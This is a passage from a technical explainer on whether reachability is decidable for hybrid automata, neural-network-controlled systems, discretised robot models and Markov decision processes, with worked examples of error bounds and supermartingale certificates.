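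If the goal is reachable, software can confirm this by computing the states reachable in one step, two steps and so on. HyTech, a program for analysing hybrid automata, works this way. When both conditions hold, Henzinger and colleagues can modify the automaton slightly so that this computation always ends. Without the conditions, the computation may run forever if the goal is unreachable.

### A neural network as the controller

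Neural networks now control many robots. At each step, the network reads the state and outputs a command, and the physical system it controls, called the plant, moves to a new state. The policy is already fixed, so the only question is whether it ever brings the system into a bad state.

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that reachability is undecidable for a system (the plant) controlled by a neural network, even if the plant only copies the network's command into its new state. Each neuron in the network is a ReLU, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The network simulates a two-counter machine, and the plant's state is $(c_0,c_1,p)$, where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the counters and $p$ is the current line number.

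The network first has to recognise the current line. For line $\ell$, a few neurons compute

$$z=\max\{0,\ p-\ell+1\},\qquad a=\max\bigl\{0,\ z-2\max\{0,\,z-1\}\bigr\}.$$

If $p=\ell$, then $z=1$ and $a=1$. If $p$ is smaller, $z$ and $a$ are both 0. If $p$ is larger, $z$ is at least 2, so $z-2(z-1)=2-z$ is at most 0, and $a$ is again 0.

Suppose line $\ell$ adds 1 to the first counter. The part of the network for this line then outputs

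$$(c_0+a,\ \ c_1,\ \ p+a).$$

When line 2 is such an instruction, it turns $(5,3,2)$ into $(6,3,3)$ but leaves $(5,3,4)$ unchanged. Subtraction similarly sets the counter to $\max\{0,\,c_0-a\}$. For a zero test, $\max\{0,\,a-c_0\}$ is 1 exactly when the line is active and the counter is 0, so the network can use this value to change the next line number.

The parts for all the lines work at the same time, and the network adds up their outputs. With five instructions and a STOP line, the outputs for the first counter in state $(5,3,2)$ are four 5s and one 6, which add up to 26. Subtracting four copies of the input leaves 6, the correct new value. At the STOP line, every part copies its input, so the state no longer changes. The system therefore reaches a state with the STOP line's number exactly when the machine halts.

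The network needs only integer weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers between input and output. A single hidden layer is also enough if it can be as wide as necessary. Schilling and Zimmermann place the original layers side by side in one wide layer, so seven passes through the new network compute the same result as one pass through the original. A marker advances one place on each pass, and the target counts as reached only on every seventh pass.

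The loop between network and plant causes the difficulty. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) covers a single pass, where the problem is whether some input that satisfies given linear conditions leads to an output that satisfies others. This is decidable because each ReLU neuron either passes its sum on or outputs 0. A network with $n$ such neurons therefore has at most $2^n$ patterns of behavior to try, and fixing a pattern leaves only a linear program.

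With the loop, reachability is still semi-decidable for many plants. If there is one starting state, a computer can simulate the system. If the starting states form a region with flat sides, a ReLU network maps it to finitely many such regions. If the plant does too, a computer can work out all the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on, and check each set against the target. Schilling and Zimmermann extend this to every plant whose behaviour a finite automaton can check by reading the binary digits of the numbers involved. These include plants that switch between finitely many linear modes, which can describe adaptive cruise control.

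### Unlimited precision or unlimited range

A stack stored in a real number $x$ needs unlimited precision, because each pop doubles any error in $x$. An error of $10^{-6}$ grows to about 0.52 after 19 pops, which exceeds 1/2 and makes the top bit unreliable. The base-4 version fails sooner, because each pop multiplies the error by 4. After nine pops, the same initial error grows to about 0.26, which is more than the gap between the values of $x$ that encode a top bit of 0 and those that encode a top bit of 1.

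The counters in Schilling and Zimmermann's network are whole numbers, so storing them doesn't require fine precision, but it does require unlimited range. A robot that used its position as a counter, at one micrometre per unit, would have to travel more than 100 million light years to reach $2^{100}$, the count a two-counter machine may need to store the number 100.

Blanc and Bournez (2023), in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, describe a long-standing informal conjecture that undecidability arises only in systems that are infinitely sensitive to small changes, and never in real ones. People who verify continuous systems came to suspect this after observing that some tools finish in practice despite the undecidability theorems.

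### When noise restores decidability

One way to make the conjecture precise is to let noise move the state by any distance less than $\varepsilon$ after each step. A reachability question is then robust if the exact system reaches the goal, or if, for some $\varepsilon>0$, no such noise could take it there.

A system that starts at 1 and halves its state at each step never reaches $-1$. Noise below 1/4 cannot push it below $-1/2$, so the question of whether it reaches $-1$ is robust. The exact system never reaches 0 either, but it gets so close that even the slightest noise could move it there, so the question of whether it reaches 0 is not robust.

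In *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* (2001), Asarin and Bouajjani prove that reachability is decidable for several classes of systems if every reachability question is robust. Martin Fränzle made a related argument for hybrid systems in 1999. Blanc and Bournez extend the result to any computable map on a bounded box that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor.

The algorithm runs two searches side by side. One simulates the exact system and halts if it reaches the goal. The other covers the box with finitely many balls of radius below $\delta$ and draws an arrow from each ball to every ball that a slightly disturbed step might reach. If no path of arrows leads from the start to the goal, the goal is unreachable and the search halts. Otherwise, it repeats with a smaller $\delta$. If noise below $\varepsilon$ cannot take the system to the goal, no such path exists once $\delta$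 is below $\varepsilon/(2L+2)$. So for every robust question, one of the two searches halts.

No algorithm can tell in general which questions are robust. If the exact system reaches the goal, the question is robust by definition, so the answer to every non-robust question is no. An algorithm that recognised robust questions could run the two searches on those and answer no to all the others. This would decide reachability for Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, which is impossible. An engineer can start the searches but cannot always find out in advance whether they will finish.

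Robust questions can also be hard. Suppose a system tolerates noise of size $2^{-q(n)}$ on questions of $n$ bits, where $q$ is a polynomial. Blanc and Bournez show that memory polynomial in $n is then enough to answer them, because the algorithm needs only polynomially many digits to specify any one of the small balls. Blanc (2026) proves in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* that the problem is PSPACE-complete under some additional assumptions, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely.

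Sicun Gao, Soonho Kong and Edmund Clarke avoid the need for robustness by relaxing the question. In their approach, called delta-reachability, the user chooses a tolerance $\delta>0$ and limits the time and the number of mode switches. The algorithm then answers either that the goal is unreachable or that a change of at most $\delta$ to the system would make it reachable. When both are true, as for the halving system and the goal 0, either answer is acceptable. If the goal is a set of crash states, the second answer is useful even when the exact system is safe, because a robot that a tiny disturbance could crash is unreliable.

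### When noise does not help

Reachability remains undecidable under other models of imprecision. Henzinger and Raskin (2000), in *Robust undecidability of timed and hybrid systems*, prove this for automata that cannot distinguish between sufficiently similar trajectories. Their proofs are new, since earlier ones encoded each computation in a single, perfectly timed trajectory, which suggested that imprecision might block them. The result does not contradict Asarin and Bouajjani, because what counts as "sufficiently similar" can become stricter from one trajectory to the next, whereas a robust "no" needs one noise level that works for all trajectories.

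Random noise can even make the problem harder. According to *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009), Asarin and Pieter Collins found that the computational power of Turing machines exposed to small random errors corresponds to the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which is above the halting problem.

Noise also fails to restore decidability if the state has unlimited range, because a system can then store its memory in whole numbers and correct small errors as it goes. One function that does this is

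$$x\ \mapsto\ x-0.2\,\sin(2\pi x),$$

which leaves every whole number where it is and pulls nearby numbers towards it. It moves 3.1 to about 2.98, which reduces the error from 0.1 to less than 0.02. If a system applies such a correction at every step, small disturbances never build up. *Analytic one-dimensional maps and two-dimensional ordinary differential equations* (2021) shows that smooth systems with only one or two dimensions can simulate Turing machines despite small errors.

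The decidability result for robust questions therefore depends on a bounded state space as well as on tolerance of noise. A robot arm in a fixed workspace has bounded joint angles and speeds, but a delivery robot whose job queue can grow without limit has an unbounded state space, however noisy its motors are.

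## Does discretising a robot's state make the question decidable?

Engineers often divide a robot's range of positions and speeds into cells and treat each cell as one state, which gives a model called an abstraction. If the robot stays in a bounded region, the model has finitely many states, and an algorithm can decide every reachability question about it. The answer carries over to the robot only if the model is similar enough to it. If the region is unbounded, the model has infinitely many states, and reachability can still be undecidable.

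### A bounded grid is decidable but large

A robot arm with six joints has an angle and a velocity for each joint, so its state has 12 dimensions. With 100 intervals per dimension, the grid has $100^{12}=10^{24}$ cells. Storing one byte per cell would take a trillion terabytes. A computer that updated a billion cells per second would need about 32 million years for one round of value iteration. Halving the width of the intervals multiplies the number of cells by $2^{12}=4{,}096$.

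A description of the grid can be much shorter than a list of its cells. Eighty on-off variables are enough to number all $10^{24}$ cells, and a few rules may be enough to specify how each action changes the variables. The difficulty of a question about such a compact description depends on whether it concerns a trajectory or a policy:

- Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some sequence of actions reaches the goal when every action has a single outcome. The sequence may have exponentially many steps, but an algorithm can search for it without storing it all at once.
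- Michael Littman proved in 1997 that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether some policy reaches the goal with at least a given probability. Any algorithm for this problem needs exponential time in the worst case.

Leaving out the joint angles is one way to keep the model small. *Efficient Control via Reachability Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Grover, 2024) describes a robot arm that moves items from a box to a tray. The model has 14 variables and just over a million states, and its actions are high-level steps such as moving to a certain pose. A fault can leave the robot in an unexpected state, so the model checker PRISM computed an action for every state, not just those on a planned route. This also revealed states from which the robot could not finish its task. Engineers could then add recovery actions, some of which need human help.

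In a second application, Grover and colleagues looked for the cheapest way to find a faulty component in a satellite. The number of states grew too large for the model checker, so they used random simulations to pick out the important states and decisions and removed the rest.

### An unbounded grid can still be undecidable

A robot moves on an endless grid with walls along its left and bottom edges. Its position is $(x,y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are its distances in cells from the left and bottom walls. The controller has finitely many modes and can sense only whether the robot is touching each wall. At each step it moves the robot by at most one cell and selects the next mode.

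Such a robot can carry out the program of any two-counter machine. Its coordinates are the counters, and touching a wall is the zero test. Each line of the program becomes a mode. In the doubling program from the section on undecidability, for example, line 1 becomes "if the robot is touching the left wall, switch to mode 4; otherwise step left and switch to mode 2". Lines 2 and 3, which add 1 to $y$, become steps up, and line 4 becomes the halting mode. A robot that starts in mode 1 at $(2,0)$ moves as follows:

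$$(2,0)\to(1,0)\to(1,1)\to(1,2)\to(0,2)\to(0,3)\to(0,4).$$

The robot then touches the left wall in mode 1 and halts, having doubled 2 to 4. The controller has only four modes and stores no numbers, because the robot's position encodes them.

The robot enters its halting mode if and only if the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide for every such controller whether the robot ever enters that mode. Larger cells do not make the question decidable. The construction still works if the cells are a metre wide and the robot returns to the centre of its cell after every step to correct small errors.

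The question becomes decidable if the space is bounded or the robot has no wall sensors. In a bounded room, the robot has only finitely many combinations of mode and position, as with bounded counters. Without wall sensors, the controller goes through the same sequence of modes wherever the robot is. If it has $m$ modes, then after $m$ steps it has either entered the halting mode or begun to repeat earlier modes.

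### When the grid gives the wrong answer

A robot that moves exactly 1 mm to the right at each step reaches a goal 1 metre to its right after 1,000 steps. Suppose a model divides its path into cells 100 mm wide and rounds its position to the centre of the cell after every step. The robot must move 50 mm from the centre to leave a cell, but each rounding cancels the 1 mm it has just moved, so in the model it never leaves its first cell.

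Rounding can also make the robot too fast. If the cells are 1.5 mm wide, a step of 1 mm from the centre of a cell ends in the next cell, and rounding moves the robot to that cell's centre. The modelled robot therefore advances 1.5 mm per step and arrives after 667 steps, so the model would wrongly show that the robot can meet a deadline of 700 steps.

A more cautious abstraction includes a transition from one cell to another whenever *some* point in the first leads to the second. It includes every real trajectory, so if the model cannot reach an unsafe cell, neither can the robot. But it may also include trajectories the robot cannot follow. From most points in a 10 cm cell, a step of 1 mm ends in the same cell, so the model has a transition from each cell back to itself. It therefore contains a trajectory that stays in the first cell forever, so one cannot use it to prove that the robot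 arrives.

Replacing these transitions with probabilities creates a different error. If the robot is equally likely to be anywhere in its cell, it leaves at the next step with probability 0.01. A Markov chain with this probability takes 1,000 steps on average to cross ten cells, with a standard deviation of about 315 steps. The real robot, starting at the left edge of the first cell, always takes 1,000 steps. The chain's crossing time varies because its state doesn't record how far the robot has moved within its cell.

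Another approach is to design the controller together with the cells. In *Discrete Abstractions for Robot Motion Planning and Control in Polygonal Environments*, Belta, Isler and Pappas (2023) divide a flat workspace into triangles, plan a route from triangle to triangle, and generate a control law that makes the robot follow it. One such law assigns a velocity to each corner of a triangle and uses weighted averages in between. If all three velocities have a component of at least 0.1 metres per second towards the exit side, and none points out through another side, the same is true of the averages. The robot must then leave through the exit side, within 10 seconds if the triangle is 1 metre deep in that direction. Each transition in the finite model therefore corresponds to a movement that the controller guarantees from every point of the triangle.

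### Error bounds for a fixed number of steps

If the robot's movements are random, one can often calculate how much error a grid introduces. Suppose the transition probabilities are Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, meaning that for any action and any two states at distance $d$, the probabilities of moving into any given set differ by at most $Ld$. Suppose also that the goal consists of whole cells, and that the model gives every point in a cell the transition probabilities of one representative point at most $\delta$ away.

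Let $E_k$ be the largest error in the highest probability of reaching the goal within $k$ steps. One more step adds an error of at most $L\delta$, because the model starts from the representative instead of the true state. It also carries over the error from the remaining $k$ steps. So

$$E_{k+1}\le E_k+L\delta,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad E_N\le N L\delta.$$

Alessandro Abate, Sadegh Soudjani and others proved bounds of this kind in 2010 and 2011. Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2016) note in *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* that, under suitable continuity assumptions, a fine enough partition gives any desired precision for a fixed number of steps.

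The required partition can be very fine. Suppose a robot in a 10 m by 10 m room ends each step near its intended position, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 4 cm in each direction. Then $L$ is about 10 per metre. To keep the error bound below 0.05 over 100 steps, $\delta$ can be at most 0.05 mm, which requires about 20 billion cells. For 1,000 steps, the bound requires a hundred times as many. The real error may be much smaller than the bound.

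Less noise makes $L$ larger. Without noise, two starting points usually lead to different points, however close together the starts are. The probability of landing exactly on one of those points is 1 from one start and 0 from the other, so no constant $L$ works. The bound therefore does not cover the robot that moves exactly 1 mm per step.

### Intervals instead of single probabilities

An interval MDP gives each transition between cells a range of probabilities that includes the true probability from every point in the first cell. Solving it once with the least favourable probabilities and once with the most favourable gives a lower and an upper bound on the true value.

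Suppose that from anywhere in a certain cell, an action has three possible outcomes. The robot reaches the goal with probability 0.5 to 0.7, stays in the cell with probability 0.2 to 0.4, and falls into a pit with probability 0 to 0.2. If this is the only action, the bounds are as follows:

- **Lower bound:** the least favourable probabilities are 0.5 for the goal, 0.2 for the pit and 0.3 for staying. The value then satisfies $v=0.5+0.3v$, so $v=5/7$, or about 0.71.
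- **Upper bound:** the most favourable probabilities are 0.7 for the goal, 0 for the pit and 0.3 for staying. The robot then reaches the goal with probability 1.

Smaller cells usually give narrower intervals, because the points in them are more alike. If the ranges shrink to 0.58–0.62 for the goal, 0.28–0.32 for staying and 0.08–0.12 for the pit, the bounds become about 0.83 and 0.89.

The lower bound also comes with a policy that assigns an action to each cell. A robot that follows this policy reaches the goal with at least the calculated probability, because its true transition probabilities always lie within the intervals. The bounds hold even without a deadline, but they may be too far apart to be useful. For the robot that moves 1 mm per step, the probability of leaving a 10 cm cell at the next step is 0 from some points and 1 from others. The interval for that transition is therefore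 0 to 1, and the bounds on the probability of ever reaching the goal are also 0 and 1.

### Why an unlimited horizon needs more

The error bound $NL\delta$ grows without limit as $N$ increases, so it gives no information about reaching a goal with no deadline. One solution is to show that almost every trajectory is decided early. Tkachev and colleagues consider a robot that must reach a goal while staying in a safe set. Suppose that for some $m$ and some $\beta<1$, the probability of spending $m$ steps in the safe set without reaching the goal is at most $\beta$, whatever the starting state and policy. Then the probability that the outcome is undecided after $mn$ steps is at most $\beta^n$. With $m=10$ and $\beta=\tfrac12$, it is below 0.01 after 70 steps, so a grid accurate for 70 steps is enough.

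This condition fails if some policy can keep the robot forever in a part of the safe set outside the goal. Tkachev and colleagues call such a part weakly absorbing. It resembles an end component, except that its states need not all be reachable from one another. They prove that for continuous models with a closed and bounded safe set, the condition holds exactly when there is no weakly absorbing part. If there is one, it may still be possible to find a region around it from which the robot reaches the goal with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Counting that region as failure adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$.

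Results for a fixed number of steps may not hold over an unlimited time. In a case study by Tkachev and colleagues, two towns each have a wind farm and an energy store and share a nuclear power plant. The controller sets the plant's output each day and divides it between the towns. The task is to keep both energy levels in the safe set, between 0.2 and 1.5. The highest probability of doing so for 100 days is practically 1 from most of the safe set, but over an unlimited time it is 0 because no part of the safe set is weakly absorbing. An unusual run of supply and demand eventually pushes a level out of range.

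A simpler example shows that even exact answers for every finite number of steps may not determine whether an agent can stay safe forever. An agent chooses a whole number, then counts down from it, and 1 is unsafe. For any given number of steps, it can stay safe with probability 1 by choosing a large enough number, but its probability of staying safe forever is 0 whatever number it chooses. The two probabilities can differ because the agent has infinitely many first moves.

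Discretising the actions can have a similar effect. In an example from Grover and colleagues, a robot must stay between $-1$ and $1$ forever. At each step, it chooses a number $a$ from $-1$ to $1$ and lands at a uniformly random point between $a-1$ and $a+1$. If it always chooses $a=0$, it stays safe with probability 1. If the model allows only the actions $-0.95,\,-0.85,\,\dots,\,0.95$, the best choices are $-0.05$ and $0.05$, and each takes the robot out of the safe set with probability 0.025 per step. The robot then stays safe for 100 steps with probability about 0.08, and forever with probability 0. With a finer grid of actions, the probability of staying safe forever is still 0 unless the grid contains exactly 0.

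### Approximation without a fixed grid

Grover and colleagues ask what one must assume about an MDP with uncountably many states and actions to estimate its value reliably with no deadline. They assume the states and actions form closed and bounded sets, or more generally compact ones. The table lists their other assumptions.

| Assumption | Why the method needs it |
|---|---|
| One can compute distances between states and between actions | To apply a result for one state to the states nearby |
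| One can approximate the maximum of a function over the available actions | There may be infinitely many actions to compare |
| One can approximate the expected value of the next state | The sum in the value equation becomes an integral |
| One can check whether a state belongs to the goal set | To know which states have value 1 |
| Sampling eventually comes arbitrarily close to every reachable state and available action | To avoid missing a way to the goal |
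| The value changes between neighbouring states and actions at most at a known rate | To draw conclusions about states between the samples |
| For upper bounds only: every policy reaches the goal or a known set of hopeless states with probability 1 | To make the upper bounds fall to the true value |

Most practical models meet the first four assumptions. The sampling assumption requires samples to be close in their effects as well as in position. Suppose an agent can choose any number from 0 to 1, and 0 takes it to the goal while every other number leaves it where it is. The samples 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on come arbitrarily close to 0, but none of them takes the agent to the goal, so an algorithm that tries only these samples cannot detect that the goal is reachable.

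The assumption about the rate of change is more restrictive. Suppose the value at position $s$ is $\cos^2(10\pi s)$. It is 1 at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, but 0 halfway between them. Sampling only those positions might suggest that the value is 1 everywhere. If we know that the value changes by at most 31.5 per unit of distance, we can tell that samples 0.1 apart are too sparse to rule out a drop to 0. Knowing only that some limit on the rate exists is not enough, because for any finite set of samples there is a function that oscillates fast enough between them for the samples to miss the oscillation.

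Limiting how fast the value changes is a weaker requirement than limiting how fast the transition probabilities change. The robot that moves exactly 1 mm per step reaches its goal from every starting point on its path, so its value is 1 throughout, even though its transitions have no Lipschitz constant. The value may also jump at known places, such as the edge of a cliff, where a small step sideways can reduce the robot's chance of success to 0. Grover and colleagues allow for this by dividing the terrain along the cliff and never using a sample from one side to estimate values on the other.

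Their first algorithm computes lower bounds. It repeatedly picks a state and an action, updates the bound for that pair using the value equation, and extends the result to nearby pairs. For example, if the value changes by at most 0.5 per metre and is at least 0.8 at one point, it is at least 0.6 at any point 0.4 metres away. The bounds rise towards the true value, so whether the value exceeds a threshold is semi-decidable under these assumptions.

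The second algorithm also computes upper bounds and stops when the lower and upper bounds are close enough. Its bounds are correct even if the user stops it early. Grover and colleagues need the last assumition in the table to guarantee that it finishes. This assumption excludes end components that lie outside both the goal and the hopeless states, because such components can keep the upper bounds too high. It also excludes systems that get closer and closer to the goal without reaching it, which cannot happen with finitely many states. No algorithm can check in general whether a system meets this assumption, because deciding whether a probabilistic program terminates almost surely is a special case.

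Unlike a method that updates every cell of a grid equally often, the second algorithm can concentrate on states that the robot is likely to visit and actions that still look promising. Grover and colleagues tested a prototype on two small navigation problems:

| Problem | Width of the final interval | Updates | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension, four actions | 0.05 | 236,000 | 9 seconds | 0.5 GB |
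| Two dimensions, two actions | 0.1 | 605,000 | 620 seconds | about 3 GB |

In the one-dimensional problem, a vehicle between $-1$ and 1 has to reach 1 without being pulled into $-1$. It has an emergency thruster that explodes with probability 20%. In the results, the thruster is best around the midpoint, but ordinary thrust to the right is better from about 0.05 onwards.

The second problem took about 70 times as long as the first, although it had only one more dimension and a less demanding target. Grover and colleagues did not optimise the prototype for speed, and Grover writes that the algorithms may still be far from practical use. The robot arm and satellite applications used finite models instead.

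### Robots with exact decision procedures

For some continuous systems, an algorithm can decide reachability without approximation. For example, an algorithm can decide whether a vehicle with a minimum turning radius can move in a plane from one position and direction to another without hitting polygonal obstacles. The worst-case running time is exponential in a polynomial of the number of obstacle corners and the number of bits that specify their positions.

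Cheng, Pappas and Kumar (2007), in *Decidability of Motion Planning with Differential Constraints*, study robots whose movements obey differential equations, such as a car that cannot slide sideways. They describe the general decidability question as open. Their partial answer covers systems whose trajectories have an explicit formula when the controls are piecewise continuous and depend on finitely many parameters. They give conditions under which their algorithm decides whether a suitable path exists, and show that several non-trivial planning problems meet these conditions. The results concern whether some trajectory reaches the goal, assuming the robot follows its planned path exactly.

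## How can one particular policy be shown to reach its goal?

Often a policy already exists, written by an engineer or learned by trial and error, and someone has to show that it works. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, but this does not make reachability decidable, since the MDP built from a two-counter machine already has only one policy. A proof therefore has to use something particular about the system. If the transition probabilities are known, one can look for a certificate, a function on the states with properties that can be checked one step at a time. If they are unknown, the evidence has to come from trajectories.

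### A function that falls on average

Let $V$ assign a nonnegative number to each state, and let $e$ be a positive number. Suppose that under the policy, at every state outside the goal, the expected value of $V$ after the next step is at least $e$ below its current value. Then the policy reaches the goal with probability 1, and from a start state $s$ it takes at most $V(s)/e$ steps on average.

To prove this, let $T$ be the number of steps until arrival and $X_k$ the state after $k$ steps. Each step before arrival lowers $V$ by at least $e$ on average, so for every $n$

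$$0\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(X_{\min(T,n)})\bigr]\ \le\ V(s)-e\cdot\mathbb{E}[\min(T,n)].$$

Hence $\mathbb{E}[\min(T,n)]\le V(s)/e$. Letting $n$ grow gives the same bound for $\mathbb{E}[T]$, and a time with a finite average is finite with probability 1.

Such a function is called a ranking supermartingale. A supermartingale is a random quantity that never rises in expectation. For example, suppose a walk on 0, 1, 2, … steps down with probability 0.6 and up with probability 0.4. The function $V(n)=n$ falls by $0.6-0.4=0.2$ per step on average, so the walk reaches 0 from $n$ in at most $5n$ steps on average.

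The theorem fails if $V$ can be negative or if its average decrease per step can become arbitrarily small. On the walk that steps up with probability 0.6, the function $-n$ falls by 0.2 per step on average, but it is negative. The function $(3/4)^n$ is positive and loses about 1.7% of its value per step on average, but this loss shrinks towards 0 as $n$ grows. The walk reaches 0 from 3 with a probability of only $8/27$, so neither function guarantees arrival.

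*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) shows that in a finite MDP, a ranking supermartingale exists exactly when the policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. The expected number of remaining steps is then a ranking supermartingale, because it falls by 1 on average with each step.

With infinitely many states, a policy may reach its goal with probability 1 even though no non-negative function falls by a fixed amount in expectation at every step before the goal. For example, the fair walk, which steps up or down with probability 1/2 each, reaches 0 with probability 1 but takes infinitely long on average, which rules out such a function. We can instead use $V(n)=n$, which does not rise in expectation. A non-negative quantity that does not rise in expectation climbs from $n$ to $m$ or higher with probability at most $n/m$. The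 walk has only finitely many positions between 0 and $m$, so it eventually reaches 0 or $m$. It therefore reaches 0 with probability at least $1-n/m$ for every $m$, and so with probability 1.

Other rules for countable chains are complete, meaning that a suitable function exists whenever the chain reaches the goal with probability 1. This is consistent with undecidability because the function may have no finite description that a computer can check. If every such function had one, a computer could confirm almost-sure termination by trying one description after another, which Kaminski and Katoen showed to be impossible.

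### Barriers for safety

A barrier certificate is a non-negative function $B$ that is at least 1 at every unsafe state and does not increase in expectation at any other state. If such a function exists, the probability of reaching an unsafe state from a state $s$ is at most $B(s)$.

These conditions resemble the inequalities of the linear program for finite MDPs, with the unsafe states in place of the goal, and the same argument proves the bound. $B$ is at least the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 0 steps, and therefore within 1 step, 2 steps and so on. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) uses this argument for systems with real-valued states.

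Suppose 0 is the unsafe state of the walk that steps up with probability 0.6. The function $B(n)=(2/3)^n$ is 1 at 0 and solves the value equation, so at every other state its expected value after one step equals its current value. The walk therefore hits 0 from $n$ with probability at most $(2/3)^n$, which is about 0.0003 for $n=20$. This bound is exact by the earlier formula for the biased walk.

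*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) combines the two kinds of argument to certify ω-regular properties. These are properties of infinite trajectories that a finite automaton can check, such as visiting one set infinitely often and another only finitely often. In the paper's example, a casino lends money to a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets one dollar at a time on a coin toss. The gambler wins each toss with probability $1/2$ while solvent and $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ while in debt. The casino wants to know whether the gambler will end up in debt forever.

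A solvent gambler follows a fair walk and falls into debt with probability 1. When $\varepsilon=0.2$, a gambler in debt wins each bet with probability 0.4, so the chance of ever getting out of a one-dollar debt is $2/3$. The gambler escapes from debt at least $k$ times with probability $(2/3)^k$, which tends to 0 as $k$ grows, so with probability 1 the gambler eventually stays in debt. Abate and Ichtchenko prove that certificates for steps of this kind exist for every ω-regular property that holds with probability 1 on a countable chain. Earlier rules could fail to prove some true properties.

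### Reaching a goal while avoiding danger

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use a single function to certify that a system reaches its goal safely with probability at least $p$. The function $V$ must meet four conditions:

- It is never negative.
- It is at most 1 at every start state.
- It is at least $1/(1-p)$ at every unsafe state.
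- Outside the goal, it falls by at least a fixed amount in expectation wherever it is at most $1/(1-p)$.

For $p=0.9$, the function must be at least 10 at every unsafe state. A non-negative quantity that does not rise on average gets from 1 to 10 with probability at most 1/10. If the function never reaches 10, its steady average decrease takes the system to the goal.

Suppose the walk that steps down with probability 0.6 starts at 3 and must reach 0 before 16. The function $1.2^{\,n-3}$ is 1 at the start and about 10.7 at 16. Each step multiplies it by $0.4\cdot1.2+0.6/1.2=0.98$ on average, so the walk reaches 16 first with probability at most $1/10.7$, and reaches 0 first with probability at least 0.9. The function $1.4^{\,n-3}$ gives a lower bound of about 0.987, and the true probability is about 0.996.

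### How to find a certificate

One way to find such a function is to fix its form and let a solver find the coefficients. For the walk that steps down with probability 0.6, the form $V(n)=an+b$ falls by $0.2a$ on average, so any $a>0$ and $b\ge0$ will do. For more complicated systems, Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, use polynomials and pass the resulting inequalities to a constraint solver. They gave the first certificate for ω-regular properties that hold with at least a given probability instead of probability 1.

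They illustrate it with a walk on the real line that starts between 2 and 3. Each step adds a uniformly random number between $-2$ and 1, and the walk freezes if it passes 100. The task is to show that it visits the negative numbers infinitely often with high probability. Their certificate has one function for staying out of trouble and another for returning to the target. For the first, one can take $x-100$, which starts at $-97$ or below, falls by 0.5 per step on average and has a range of 3 for each change. Their formula then bounds the chance of freezing by

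$$\exp\!\Bigl(-\frac{8\cdot97\cdot0.5}{3^2}\Bigr)\approx 2\cdot10^{-19}.$$

For the second, one can take $x+2$, replaced by 0 wherever it is negative. On average, it falls by 0.5 per step at every positive $x$ up to 100, so a walk that does not freeze keeps coming back.

Žikelić and colleagues use neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons for both the policy and $V$. A learner trains the networks to meet the conditions at sample points. A verifier then checks the conditions over a whole bounded region, using a grid that has a point within distance $\tau$ of every state. Suppose that $V$, the policy and the system's dynamics change by at most $L_V$, $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ per unit of distance. Between a grid point and a nearby state, the expected fall in $V$ then differs by at most

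$$\tau K,\qquad K=L_V\bigl(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\bigr).$$

If $V$ falls on average by more than $\tau K$ at every grid point, it also falls on average everywhere between them. With all three constants equal to 1 and $\tau=0.01$, the fall must exceed 0.03. When the check fails at some point, the learner trains on that point and the verifier repeats the check with a finer grid. After three hours the program stops and returns "Unknown".

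The table gives the highest probabilities that they could certify. The last column is for an older method that they extended for comparison. That method first finds a function for reaching the goal and then derives a safety bound from it.

| Task | Combined certificate | Safety considered afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Balancing a pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
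| Avoiding two obstacles | 90.4% | none found |

These systems are small (the pendulum's state consists of an angle and a speed), and the verifier's grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) also trains a controller and a certificate together for systems that obey stochastic differential equations.

Reinforcement learning may produce certificates as a by-product. Many of its algorithms estimate a policy's discounted return, the expected sum of its future rewards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with suitable rewards, subtracting this return from its maximum gives a certificate if a bound on certain expected waiting times holds.

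If the robot that always tries the stairs gets a reward of 1 for every step on the platform and $\gamma=0.9$, its return from the platform is 10. Its return $R$ from $s$ satisfies $R=0.9\,(0.5\,R+0.5\cdot10)$, so $R$ is about 8.18. The certificate is therefore 0 on the platform and 1.82 at $s$, and each attempt from $s$ reduces it to 0.91 on average.

Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a slippery maze with 400 cells and eight ω-regular tasks. For each task, they used one policy that succeeds with probability 1 and one that does not. The resulting functions passed every check for the first policy and failed for the second. They calculated the returns exactly, which is possible only because the maze is finite. For larger systems, a neural network would have to approximate the return. They report that no method yet learns ω-regular certificates from data.

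### Why a failed search proves nothing

Žikelić and colleagues also tried to certify policies that they had trained only briefly. With the policies fixed, the program found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also adjust the policies, it certified a success probability of 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but failed on the pendulum. A finer grid, a larger network or more time might have produced a certificate, so the failures do not show that the original policies were bad.

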